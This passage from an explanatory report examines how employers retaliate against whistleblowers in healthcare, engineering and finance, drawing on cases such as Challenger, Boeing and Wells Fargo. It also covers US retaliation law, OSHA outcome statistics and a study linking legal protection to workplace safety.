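Colleagues can exclude a whistleblower as effectively as managers can. McDonald and Ahern (2000) surveyed 95 nurses in Western Australia for *The Professional Consequences of Whistleblowing by Nurses*. Of those who had reported misconduct, 14% said their peers rejected them, 14% said people treated them as traitors and 16% said they received threats. Formal penalties were less common, as 11% were reprimanded and 4% were demoted. Nurses who had stayed silent described few professional consequences.

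Drug-company insiders described similar treatment to Kesselheim and colleagues. One said that no one spoke to them after the complaint. Another said they were left out of the meetings where managers decided what illegal work to assign them.

The best-known case in engineering is Roger Boisjoly's. He worked on the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets at the contractor Morton Thiokol. In July 1985 he warned managers in writing that a failed seal could cost lives. On 27 January 1986 he argued against launching the shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

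Boisjoly then gave his memos to the presidential commission investigating the accident. He kept his job, but he said that managers cut him off from NASA, the customer for the booster he was helping to redesign, and that colleagues shunned him for endangering the company. Within months he went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress, and he later resigned. Thiokol denied punishing him. The company also took staff and duties away from his colleague Allan McDonald, who had opposed the launch and told the commission so. After members of Congress threatened the company's NASA contracts, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of the redesign.

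An employee who is excluded from meetings or information has little evidence to show a court or a personnel office. A missing invitation leaves no record, and a manager can usually give a plausible reason for it, such as wanting a customer to deal with a single contact. Exclusion also weakens the original complaint, because an engineer who no longer sees the test data cannot easily show that the danger continues.

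### Targets, reviews and pay

Some managers retaliate by making the employee fail. One insider told Kesselheim and colleagues that after the complaint the company assigned them more difficult doctors to visit, spread over a wider area. Others said that new duties made their sales quotas impossible to meet, which gave the company a reason to dismiss them. Insiders who refused to join the illegal marketing also fell behind colleagues who took part, because the marketing increased sales. A poor review could therefore be accurate about someone's sales and still result from their objection.

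A pretext, a stated reason for punishment that hides the real one, can be true. A manager can change an employee's territory in March, record a missed target in June and dismiss them in September, and every document in the file will be true. The useful evidence is outside that file and includes the employee's earlier results and whether the manager changed anyone else's territory.

Pay and ratings are a particular concern at Boeing, where some employees have to be willing to displease the company that pays them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, allows more than 1,000 Boeing staff to inspect aircraft and approve designs on its behalf, and a delivery may be late if one of them refuses approval. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert panel to review how Boeing managed safety. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's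 *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews.

Boeing had already moved the staff who did work for the FAA into a separate management structure. The panel concluded that this reduced opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them, particularly in salaries and in furlough ranking, which helps to decide who is sent home when work is short. Some of the staff said that managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not requested. The engineers' ordinary supervisors, who had authority over their pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA.

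The panel did not rule on individual cases or estimate how many people had suffered retaliation. Its findings support the claim that Boeing managers had the means to retaliate and that some staff feared they would, but they do not prove that retaliation was common. Boeing said in a statement that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up and had more to do, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

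The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, alleging, among other things, that an employee outside the delegated unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery. The member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA had made similar allegations about events between 2018 and 2020.

The new fines covered September 2023 to February 2024, so they do not show that Boeing ignored the panel's advice. Pressing an official to sign is not retaliation, but it shows why managers who want the signature should not control the official's pay and ranking.

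### Investigating the person who reported

An employer that receives a complaint can investigate the complaint, the person who made it, or both. At Boeing, an expert panel found that managers who controlled appraisals, pay, promotions and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own reporting chain. This made some employees hesitate to report, and others doubted that Speak Up, the company's reporting system, would keep them anonymous. Employees generally preferred to tell their own manager, who might have the most reason to resent the report.

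Clinicians can face a further kind of investigation because they need permission to practise. A hospital can open a professional-conduct inquiry into a doctor, restrict the doctor's right to treat patients there, or refer the doctor to the licensing body. If an American hospital restricts a doctor for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct, it must report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database. It must also report a doctor who gives up the right to treat patients there while under investigation. Any hospital where the doctor later applies must check the database. Under a federal law of 1986, courts presume that the colleagues who reviewed the doctor acted properly, so the doctor has to prove otherwise.

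Referral procedures exist to protect patients from dangerous doctors, but a malicious referral can at first look just like an honest one. Most clinicians with long careers have had a bad outcome that a hostile colleague could cite. Reviewers may find a real error without asking why the hospital chose to raise that doctor's error at that time. In 2015 Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired judge, reviewed how the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, handled whistleblowers. He recommended asking organisations that refer a doctor whether the doctor has raised concerns about patient safety. A yes would not settle the case, but it would give the council a reason to examine the timing of the referral.

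In 2009 Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle, nurses at a small hospital in Winkler County, Texas, sent the state medical board an anonymous letter about a doctor's treatment of patients. The sheriff, a friend of the doctor, opened a criminal investigation and traced the letter to them. The hospital dismissed both nurses, and prosecutors charged them with misuse of official information, arguing that Mitchell had meant to harass the doctor. The prosecutors dropped the charge against Galle, and a jury acquitted Mitchell in under an hour. The nurses later sued and received a $750,000 settlement.

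False Claims Act suits begin under seal, meaning the court keeps them secret while the government investigates. This secrecy did little to protect the anonymity of some of the drug-company insiders, because they had already complained internally and were the obvious suspects.

### Attacks on competence and mental health

In the Western Australian survey, 9% of the nurses who had reported misconduct said their employer referred them to a psychiatrist. Such a referral can shift attention from whether the ward is safe to whether the nurse is well. Managers can also threaten to discredit someone. One drug-company insider said managers warned that if investigators found anything, the company would "prove that you were a loose cannon".

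Attacks on competence are most plausible where experts can honestly disagree. Boisjoly's data on cold seals were incomplete, and he could not prove before the launch that a seal would fail. If Challenger had landed safely, his managers could have called him overcautious, and few people outside the company could have contradicted them.

Retaliation may itself cause the symptoms that an employer then cites against the employee. Thirteen of the 26 people whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia and migraines. An employer that sends a distressed employee to a doctor may be retaliating or may be taking proper care. The best evidence is whether anyone was worried about the employee's work or health before the report, but the employer usually holds the records that would show this.

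### Dismissal on another ground

In September 2013 Bill Bado, a banker at Wells Fargo in Pennsylvania, emailed the personnel department to object to instructions to open fake accounts. Eight days later the bank dismissed him, citing lateness, according to CNNMoney's *Wells Fargo Admits to Signs of Worker Retaliation*. Three years later the bank admitted that its staff had created as many as two million fake accounts. Nearly half a dozen former employees told CNNMoney that the bank had retaliated against them for trying to stop the practice.

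OSHA, which also enforces whistleblower protections in financial law, has ruled against Wells Fargo in at least three other cases. In the first, OSHA (2017) ordered the bank to reinstate a Los Angeles branch manager and pay about $5.4 million. He had received good appraisals before he told superiors and the ethics line that two bankers he supervised might be committing fraud. The bank removed him from his post, gave him 90 days to find another position at the bank and dismissed him when he could not. OSHA concluded that his reports had contributed to the dismissal. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2017), the bank said that it disagreed with the findings and that the order was preliminary because there had not yet been a hearing on the merits.

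The second case was closer to the fake-accounts scandal. In September 2011, the bank dismissed a branch manager in Pomona, California, who had objected to bankers opening accounts without customers' permission (National Law Review, 2017). OSHA ordered the bank to reinstate her and pay more than $577,500.

Of the three cases, the one at Wells Fargo has the clearest signs of pretext. A senior manager in the Chicago area told area managers and the ethics line that the company had broken financial laws, and reported being told to falsify customer information. *Wells Fargo Ordered to Pay Over $22M, Allegedly Violated Whistleblower Protection Provisions* (Saurman, 2022) reports that the bank gave no immediate reason for dismissing the manager in 2019. The bank later cited a restructuring, but OSHA's investigators found that it had treated other managers removed in the restructuring differently.

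Wells Fargo hired an outside firm to look for retaliation in cases where employees had given their names to the ethics line and lost their jobs within 12 months. Tim Sloan, then chief executive, said that a few of the hundreds of cases raised questions, and a spokeswoman agreed that this meant signs of retaliation. Sloan told staff that even one case was too many and later assured them in an interview with CNNMoney (2017) that it was safe to call the line.

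The review is evidence that most dismissals of callers did not look retaliatory on paper. But only about 40% of callers had given their names, so the reviewers could not check whether managers had guessed who the others were. Reading files one at a time can also easily miss a pretext that managers documented well.

Comparing dismissal rates would be a better test. Suppose 80 of 1,000 callers who gave their names lose their jobs within a year, compared with 50 of 1,000 similar employees who never called. About 30 dismissals would need explaining, even if every employee's file appeared to justify the dismissal. The difference still would not prove retaliation, since some employees who expect dismissal may call the line for protection. Sloan reported no such comparison.

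Dismissal is also common among employees who expose the largest corporate frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who had exposed frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 19% of them, industry regulators 16% and the media 14%. In a later version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined the 27 employee cases and found that the employee hid his or her identity in 37% of them. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% (about 14 of 17) lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

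In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was also a wrongful dismissal lawsuit. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had dismissed these employees for raising an internal warning or the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for being dismissed. As in other samples of public cases, silence biases the figure in one direction and publicity in the other, and 17 people are too few to show which bias is larger.

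A former manager at Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing self-flying air taxis, alleges in a lawsuit that the company cut software testing required by the FAA to meet a deadline, then fired the manager for reporting it internally. No court had tested these claims when the article describing them appeared (Popa, 2026, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*).

### Exclusion from the trade

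In finance, a former employer can damage a broker's career through a form it is required to file. When a registered broker leaves a US firm, the firm must state the reason on a Form U5 filed with FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, and prospective employers can read it. In November 2016, three senators wrote to Wells Fargo suggesting that the bank might have used defamatory statements on these forms to punish employees who questioned its sales practices (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2016).

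American Banker's *Senators Probe Wells for Possible Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* reported the senators' claim that forms for 200 Wells Fargo employees were inaccurate or incomplete. Such errors would be grounds for suspecting retaliation, but they could have other causes. A Wells Fargo spokeswoman said in InvestmentNews' *Elizabeth Warren questions whether Wells Fargo brokerage unit ensnared* that the bank had zero tolerance for retaliation and had set up a team to help former employees.

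Bado's dismissal left a mark on his securities licence, and he could not find another job in the industry. He worked part-time at a grocery store and nearly lost his house. The Los Angeles manager was still out of banking seven years after his dismissal, when OSHA ruled in his favour.

Elsewhere, blacklisting tends to be informal. Five of the 22 drug-company insiders described it. One said their former employer phoned their new one, which then dismissed them. Another was about to become a national trainer at a different company when a vice president had security escort them out.

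Employees can rarely prove blacklisting because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. Blacklisting by telephone may leave no record, and some employers avoid a known whistleblower without any prompting. Only 2 of the 22 insiders still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after their cases ended. None of the four outsiders, who had brought similar suits without working for the accused company, had changed jobs. Four is a very small number, but the contrast suggests that a lawsuit alone was not enough to end a career and that the insiders suffered because they depended on the industry.

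### Earnings, careers and health afterwards

The best evidence on later careers is less bleak than the interviews. Dey and colleagues found professional networking profiles for 89 whistleblowers from listed companies. On average, they started a new job 1.1 years after leaving the old one. The new job was better for 31%, equivalent for 21% and worse for 10%, while another 21% became self-employed. About 35% changed industries. An average of eight years after the lawsuit, 58% held a job at least as good as the one they had lost.

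Dey and colleagues then matched 86 of these whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position at the same companies and compared the change in each group's income. The whistleblowers' income fell by 7.3% to 8.6% relative to their coworkers', about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. The whistleblowers were also more likely to face court judgments and debt claims on their property, mainly in the first year. The two groups did not differ in divorces or criminal records.

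Both results probably understate the damage. People who never return to professional work have little reason to keep a networking profile, so the sample may leave out the worst-affected whistleblowers. Dey and colleagues also had no data on individual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone whose salary halved but who stayed in the same house would show no loss. They estimated that the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover many years of the measured loss. But only 18.5% of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so most whistleblowers in the sample received no reward to offset the loss.

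Kesselheim and colleagues heard much worse accounts. At least eight of the 22 insiders described devastating financial losses, and one lost two houses, several cars and a pension fund. Six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. The cases took almost five years on average, and most insiders worked actively with investigators, some by secretly recording colleagues. The interviews had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these troubles would have happened anyway. Of the 26 people interviewed, 22 still felt that what they had done was important.

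### How the three fields differ

The studies show that employers in different fields have different ways to retaliate, but because the samples also differ, the studies cannot show which field treats its whistleblowers worst.

| | Healthcare | Engineering | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls re-employment | Licensing bodies, hospitals that check a shared database, and former managers | A small number of manufacturers and their main customers | The former employer, through a form that later employers read |
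| What the dispute is usually about | Whether care was unsafe, often a matter of judgement | How likely a part or system is to fail, often with incomplete data | Whether a customer agreed or a figure is true, which documents can often settle |
| Where the regulator is | Near at hand, but able to act against the reporter too | Present, but reliant on the company's own staff | Inside the largest banks |

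The more technical the dispute, the easier it is for an employer to describe retaliation as a judgement about competence. A hospital can say that a surgeon is difficult or careless, and a manufacturer can say that an engineer misunderstands risk. A bank can't defend opening accounts that customers did not request as a professional judgement, so it needs an unrelated reason to act against an employee who objects, such as lateness or a restructuring. An outsider can check a claim about lateness by looking at how the bank treated other late employees, but needs another expert to check a claim about competence.

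Regulators did not reliably protect employees who raised concerns. In its *Wells Fargo Sales Practices Lessons Learned Review*, the OCC, the national bank regulator, acknowledged that in 2010 its team at the bank had linked complaints to sales incentives and then failed to take appropriate action. The bank dismissed the Los Angeles manager that year, and the Pomona dismissal followed a year later. The FAA depended on the judgement of people whose salaries Boeing set. McDonald recovered his position at Thiokol because politicians could threaten the company's main contract, a kind of pressure few whistleblowers can call on.

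How long the harm lasts may depend most on how much control the company has over the person's re-employment. Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who exposed corporate fraud had better careers afterwards than comparable journalists, and that financial analysts who did so fared no worse than comparable analysts. Neither group worked for the company it exposed. Auditors, whom the company pays, did worse. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly one in seven auditors of fraudulent companies who had not exposed the fraud. An employee depends on the company for wages, appraisals and a reference, and a nurse or broker also depends on a licence or record that the company can damage.

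## How a retaliation claim works and how often claimants win

An employee dismissed for raising a safety concern usually needs a legal claim to get the job back or recover lost pay. To win, a US claimant generally has to prove that the law protects the report, that it went to a recipient the law recognises, that the employer knew about it, and that it contributed to the dismissal. The employer can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

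Trevor Murray's claim reached the last step, but he still has received no money from it. He worked for the Swiss bank UBS in New York, writing research on securities backed by commercial mortgages, and regulations required him to write it independently of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012 he told a supervisor that two traders were asking him to publish reports that supported their strategies, and UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, according to *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. UBS has said it dismissed him in a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud or breaches of securities rules.

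### Which reports the law protects

Murray cleared the first step because he had reported a breach of regulations set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. Many employees who raise safety concerns have no such breach to report. Catherine Coward, a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia, told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible. The hospital dismissed her, and she lost her claim because understaffing broke no Georgia law.

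*Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026), a Georgetown Law Journal article on health and safety whistleblowers, opens with her case. Ali explains that most state whistleblower statutes protect only employees who report conduct that is illegal or that they reasonably believe is illegal, and many cover only public employees. The main exceptions are Maine, New York and Colorado. New York protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is legal. Maine does not require the danger to be substantial or specific, while Colorado's law is limited to dangers in the workplace. Some narrower laws also help, such as California's protection for healthcare workers who tell their superiors about a risk to patients.

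Employees whom no statute covers can sue under the public policy exception, a court-made rule against dismissing workers for acts the law encourages. In Ohio, a dental assistant and a hygienist reported a dentist who came to work hungover and dropped a drill on a patient. They lost under the state's statute because the court did not regard his behaviour as criminal, but the employer failed to end their public policy claim before trial. Coward could not bring this kind of claim because Georgia's courts do not recognise the exception.

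A retaliation claim may fail even when the employee reported a crime. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that coworkers were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime. He alleged that someone had died because lines were down during a medical emergency. Sabotaging the lines was a crime, but in 2023 the state's highest court ruled against him because it saw the criminal statute as protecting property rather than public safety.

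Ali proposes that courts everywhere accept the protection of human life as public policy. A dismissed worker would then have to show only that they told a supervisor about a reasonable health or safety concern and were dismissed for it, and the employer would lose unless it had an overriding justification. Washington's Supreme Court used similar reasoning to protect an armoured-truck driver whose employer dismissed him for leaving his truck to rescue a hostage. The proposal would have helped Coward on the question she lost, but only if Georgia's courts first accepted a kind of claim they now reject. The proposal also covers only internal reports, so an employee who went straight to a regulator would still depend on a statute.

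### Whom the employee told

Some state statutes require the employee to tell a supervisor first, and others require the employee to report to the government first. An employee without a lawyer can easily report to the wrong one first and lose protection.

The Supreme Court's decision in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) created a similar trap in federal law. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He had not reported them to the SEC. He had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he relied on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which lets whistleblowers go directly to court, gives them years to do so and awards them double their lost pay if they win.

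The Court ruled unanimously against him. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation to the SEC, and the justices applied that definition to the act's ban on retaliation. An employee who reports only to managers therefore has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports but offers less money and much less time to file a claim.

The decision is awkward because employees usually report internally first, as most of the external whistleblowers in the Australian survey had done. If managers dismiss an employee after an internal report but before he or she contacts the SEC, the stronger of the two laws does not apply.

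### Whether the report contributed to the dismissal

The claimant also has to show that the employer knew about the report. This was easy for Murray because he had told his supervisor. It is much harder for someone who used an anonymous hotline, because the anonymity meant to prevent retaliation also gives a manager grounds to deny knowing who called.

In a large company it may also be unclear whose knowledge of the complaints counts. During Murray's trial the jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant the person who made the final decision or everyone who had influenced it, including someone who merely thought "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's complaints had influenced the decision because of those complaints.

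Sarbanes-Oxley applies the contributing-factor test, under which the claimant need only show that their report played some part in the dismissal. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), about a dozen other federal whistleblower statutes use the same standard. If the claimant shows this, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not.

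Suppose a bank has to cut two jobs from a team of eight and dismisses the two people with the lowest scores. A manager who dislikes an analyst's report takes five points off her score for attitude, and she drops from fifth place to seventh. The report helped cause her dismissal, even though the job cuts were real. The bank has a defence if she would have come seventh or eighth without the deduction. But if its evidence leaves the jurors only 60% sure of that, the bank should lose, although 60% would be enough under the usual civil standard.

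In February 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Murray did not also need to prove that UBS acted with retaliatory intent, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The ruling reversed the Second Circuit, which had overturned a 2017 jury award of $903,300 because the trial judge had not told the jurors to look for such intent. A claimant therefore does not have to show that anyone bore a grudge. A manager who likes an analyst but fires her because her complaints upset the traders has still broken the law. Two of the justices added that a claimant must still show intent to discriminate, meaning that the employer treated the person differently because of the report.

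In February 2025, a year after Murray's victory, the Second Circuit overturned the verdict again, for a different reason. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The report then affects how the dismissal happens but may not be a reason for it. One of the three judges dissented.

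In his *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray told the Supreme Court that eight other federal appeals courts had adopted the looser definition. The Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). Whistleblowers therefore still do not need to prove retaliatory intent, but they face a stricter causation test in New York, Connecticut and Vermont than in much of the country.

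### When only the government can sue

An employee who reports a hazard at work, such as a missing guard on a machine, usually has to rely on section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The law covers concerns about workers' safety, so an engineer who warns that a product will injure customers needs a different statute. Section 11(c) accounted for 2,309 of the 3,243 retaliation cases that OSHA opened in fiscal year 2023.

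Workers cannot bring their own lawsuits under section 11(c). An OSHA investigator asks the employer for its account, lets the worker reply and may interview witnesses. If the investigator finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the Labor Department's lawyers decide whether to sue for the worker, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. If OSHA dismisses the complaint, the worker can ask OSHA to review the decision but can't take it to a judge.

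Sarbanes-Oxley claimants also start at OSHA, but they can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. They can also move the case to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. Twelve of the 114 Sarbanes-Oxley cases that OSHA closed in 2023 went to court this way. No section 11(c) case did so from 2018 to 2023.

In April 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) had to sue a South Dakota construction contractor that it accused of dismissing a worker for reporting a severe injury. The same month, it ordered an inspection company to reinstate and compensate an employee who had raised safety concerns about a gas pipeline in Oklahoma. The department could issue that order itself under a separate whistleblower statute for pipeline safety.

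Section 11(c) also sets a stricter test of causation. OSHA asks whether the employer would have taken the action if the worker had not made the report, so it is not enough that the report played some part. Workers who report ordinary hazards therefore face a harder test than bankers who report fraud, and they cannot go to court themselves if the government declines to.

### What happens to 100 complaints

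OSHA's most recent published outcomes are for fiscal year 2023, when it closed 3,649 retaliation cases under all the statutes it enforces. The table shows the outcomes per 100 cases for all these statutes together and for each of the two best-known laws.

| Outcome per 100 closed cases, 2023 | All statutes | Section 11(c) | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
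| The parties settled | 13.9 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| The parties settled through another authority | 9.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| The employee moved the case to federal court | 1.2 | 0 | 10.5 |
| The employee withdrew | 15.4 | 16.8 | 8.8 |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 59.0 | 57.7 | 64.0 |

Of every 100 employees whose complaints OSHA investigated, 59 had them dismissed and 15 withdrew them. About 24 reached a settlement, one went to court, and fewer than one received a finding that the employer had retaliated. Safety News Alert (2015), a trade site, explains OSHA's less obvious categories, including settlements that follow a referral to another authority.

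These 100 had already passed a first screening. In 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and opened 3,352 investigations, or about 100 for every 420 complaints. The other 320 complainants did not necessarily have bad cases, since some had come to the wrong agency. OSHA has since changed its online form to redirect such complaints.

OSHA made 64 formal findings of retaliation in 2014, 44 in 2018 and only 23 in 2023, although it closed more cases in 2023 than in either earlier year. These figures predate the Supreme Court's ruling in Murray's case, so they cannot show whether the ruling has helped claimants.

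Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the most detailed study of individual decisions, examined all of the more than 700 decisions the Labor Department made in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower provision. Commentators had called the provision one of the strongest whistleblower laws in the world. OSHA resolved 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13 (3.6%). Administrative law judges heard 93 appeals and found for the employee in 6 (6.5%).

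Employees have not done better since. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA found for the employee in 9 of 803 closed Sarbanes-Oxley cases (1.1%). Among the cases it decided for or against the employee, the figure was 9 of 475 (1.9%), still about half the rate Moberly found.

Claimants struggle outside the United States too. British law may protect an employee who tells their employer about a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, so a nurse in Coward's position would probably clear the first step. But to win an unfair dismissal claim on this ground, the employee must show that the report was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it was a contributing factor. Only a small minority of whistleblowing claims in British employment tribunals succeed at a hearing, and far more are settled or withdrawn.

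The International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that represents whistleblowers, compared court records from several dozen countries in *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?* (2021). Many countries with whistleblower laws had few or no published decisions under them, and whistleblowers lost most of the cases that were published. A country can therefore be listed as having legal protection even though hardly anyone has used it.

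### Why claims fail

**Deadlines.** An employee has 30 days from the retaliation to complain under section 11(c), according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. Many employees will spend that month appealing to the personnel department or looking for work. A short deadline works especially badly when retaliation builds up gradually. If a manager moves a worker to a worse post in March and dismisses her in September, she can challenge the dismissal by complaining in early October, but not the move. Sarbanes-Oxley originally allowed 90 days, and a third of the employees who lost before the judges in Moberly's study lost because they missed that deadline. Congress extended it to 180 days in 2010.

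**Reports and employers the law doesn't cover.** Most claims in Moberly's study failed without anyone deciding why the employer had dismissed the employee. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of claims because they missed a deadline or fell outside the statute. The same grounds accounted for 95% of employees' losses before the judges. Some employees had reported fraud in general rather than fraud against shareholders. Others worked for a private contractor or subsidiary of a public company, and the judges consistently ruled that the law didn't cover them.

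The employer holds the appraisals, the emails and the records of how it treated other staff, while the employee may have lost access to all of them on the day of the dismissal. The contributing-factor test is meant to offset this by making the employer prove its defence to a high standard, but Moberly found that OSHA tended to misapply it. Employees won 10.7% of the cases in which OSHA decided what had caused the punishment, compared with 55.6% of those in which the judges decided it. He suggested that OSHA's regulations and small budget were partly to blame.

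OSHA's whistleblower staff, who have a heavy caseload, fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA's rules allowed 90 days for an investigation, but in 2018 decisions took an average of 272 days, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Special teams have since worked through the oldest cases, and the average age of open investigations fell from 187 days in 2024 to 151 in 2025. In its budget request for 2027, OSHA proposed keeping only section 11(c) cases and moving cases under the other 24 statutes, along with 38 staff posts, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department.

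Murray's legal bills came to $1.77 million, almost twice his award, according to Claims Journal (2025). The trial court had ordered UBS to pay both, but UBS owed neither after the appeals court overturned the verdict. By then, Murray had been in dispute with the bank for about 13 years. A whistleblower who wins can recover legal fees, but a lawyer who might wait a decade to be paid has good reason to turn down a modest claim. Section 11(c) claimants avoid these bills because the government would bring any lawsuit, but it seldom does.

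### Whether low win rates mean weak claims

Employers can object that most complaints fail because most are weak. Complaining to OSHA is free and doesn't require a lawyer, so some people will complain about a dismissal that had nothing to do with their safety report. Employers can also object that win rates leave out the strongest claims, because a sensible employer settles those.

Employees who receive something from a retaliation complaint almost always get it through a settlement. In 2023, 868 cases ended in a settlement, compared with 23 findings of retaliation. Settlements can therefore make the win rate much lower than the share of claims that are valid. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are valid and that employers settle 24 of those 30. Only 6 of the remaining 76 claims are valid. Even if the agency decides every one correctly, employees will win 8% of the decided cases, although 30%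 of all claimants suffered retaliation.

Settlements can't account for most of the failures. Even if every employee who settled, withdrew or went to court in 2023 received a fair result, that would be only 41% of the total, because OSHA dismissed the other 59%. Settlements also don't explain why formal findings have become rarer, since the share of cases that settled was almost the same in 2018 (23.4%) as in 2023 (23.8%). A settlement may also be small. OSHA's outcome figures don't include the amounts, so an employee who accepted two weeks' pay counts the same as one who got her job back.

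It is harder to test whether the dismissed claims were weak. The gap between OSHA and the judges in Moberly's study suggests that some were not, since both applied the same law to the same question. But employees with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, and the judges' 55.6% comes from only about ten decisions. A better test would have independent judges decide a random sample of the complaints OSHA dismissed, without knowing the original result.

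Claims that fail on legal grounds are easier to interpret. An employee who files a complaint on day 31, or whose employer put patients at risk without breaking a law, loses whether or not the employer retaliated. Coward's hospital did not have to show that it had dismissed her for some other reason. Claims like hers are legally weak even if the employer did retaliate, so a low win rate is poor evidence that employers seldom retaliate.

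## Whether legal protection changes what employers do

A law against retaliation can work even if almost nobody wins a case under it. An employer who fears a lawsuit may leave a complainant alone, or may repair the hazard so that nobody has a reason to complain, and neither decision appears in OSHA's case files. Researchers look for such effects by comparing places that adopted a protection with places that had not. In the most thorough comparison, *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) found fewer workplace injuries in US states after courts adopted the public policy exception to at-will employment. Their 2022 working paper of the same title presents the data and estimates at length.

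### How the exception spread

A California court created the exception in 1959 for a worker fired for refusing to lie under oath. In 1973 Indiana's highest court extended it to Dorothy Frampton, who had been fired for claiming workers' compensation, the insurance for people injured at work. In 1981 the highest court in Illinois extended it to Ray Palmateer, who had given the police information about a fellow employee. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. No state has withdrawn it.

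This slow spread is useful to researchers because its timing depended a lot on chance. Judges can adopt the exception only when a suitable case reaches them, and earlier researchers had found that neither a state's economy nor its politics predicted when its judges would do so. If legislatures had passed the rule after a run of fatal accidents, its effect would be much harder to separate from that of the accidents.

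Johnson and colleagues had reason to expect the exception to reduce injuries. Most American employers pay higher insurance premiums after compensation claims, and they risk fines after complaints to OSHA. Employers who can fire workers for claiming or complaining avoid some of these costs and have less reason to prevent injuries. The exception should make injuries more expensive for employers. But it could also have increased injuries, because workers who feel sure of compensation might take less care.

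### The method, with two invented states

Johnson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a rule with the change over the same years in places that did not. Suppose state A's courts adopt the exception in 1986 and state B's never do. From 1984 to 1988, the rate of serious injuries per 100,000 workers falls from 10 to 7 in state A and from 8 to 6.4 in state B.

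The exception reduced state A's rate by an estimated 12.5%. The rate fell by 20% in state B, where the law stayed the same, so state A's rate would probably have fallen from 10 to 8 without the exception. It fell to 7, which is 12.5% lower than 8. Comparing the two states only in 1988 would wrongly suggest that the exception made work more dangerous, and looking only at state A would overstate its effect as 30%.

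The estimate depends on the assumption that state A would otherwise have followed the same trend as state B. If state A had also closed its mines in 1986, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting improvement in safety to the courts.

For many states and years, Johnson and colleagues estimated this equation:

$$\ln y_{st} = \beta\,PP_{st} + \delta_s + \varphi_s t + \gamma_{dt} + X_{st}\,\omega + \varepsilon_{st}$$

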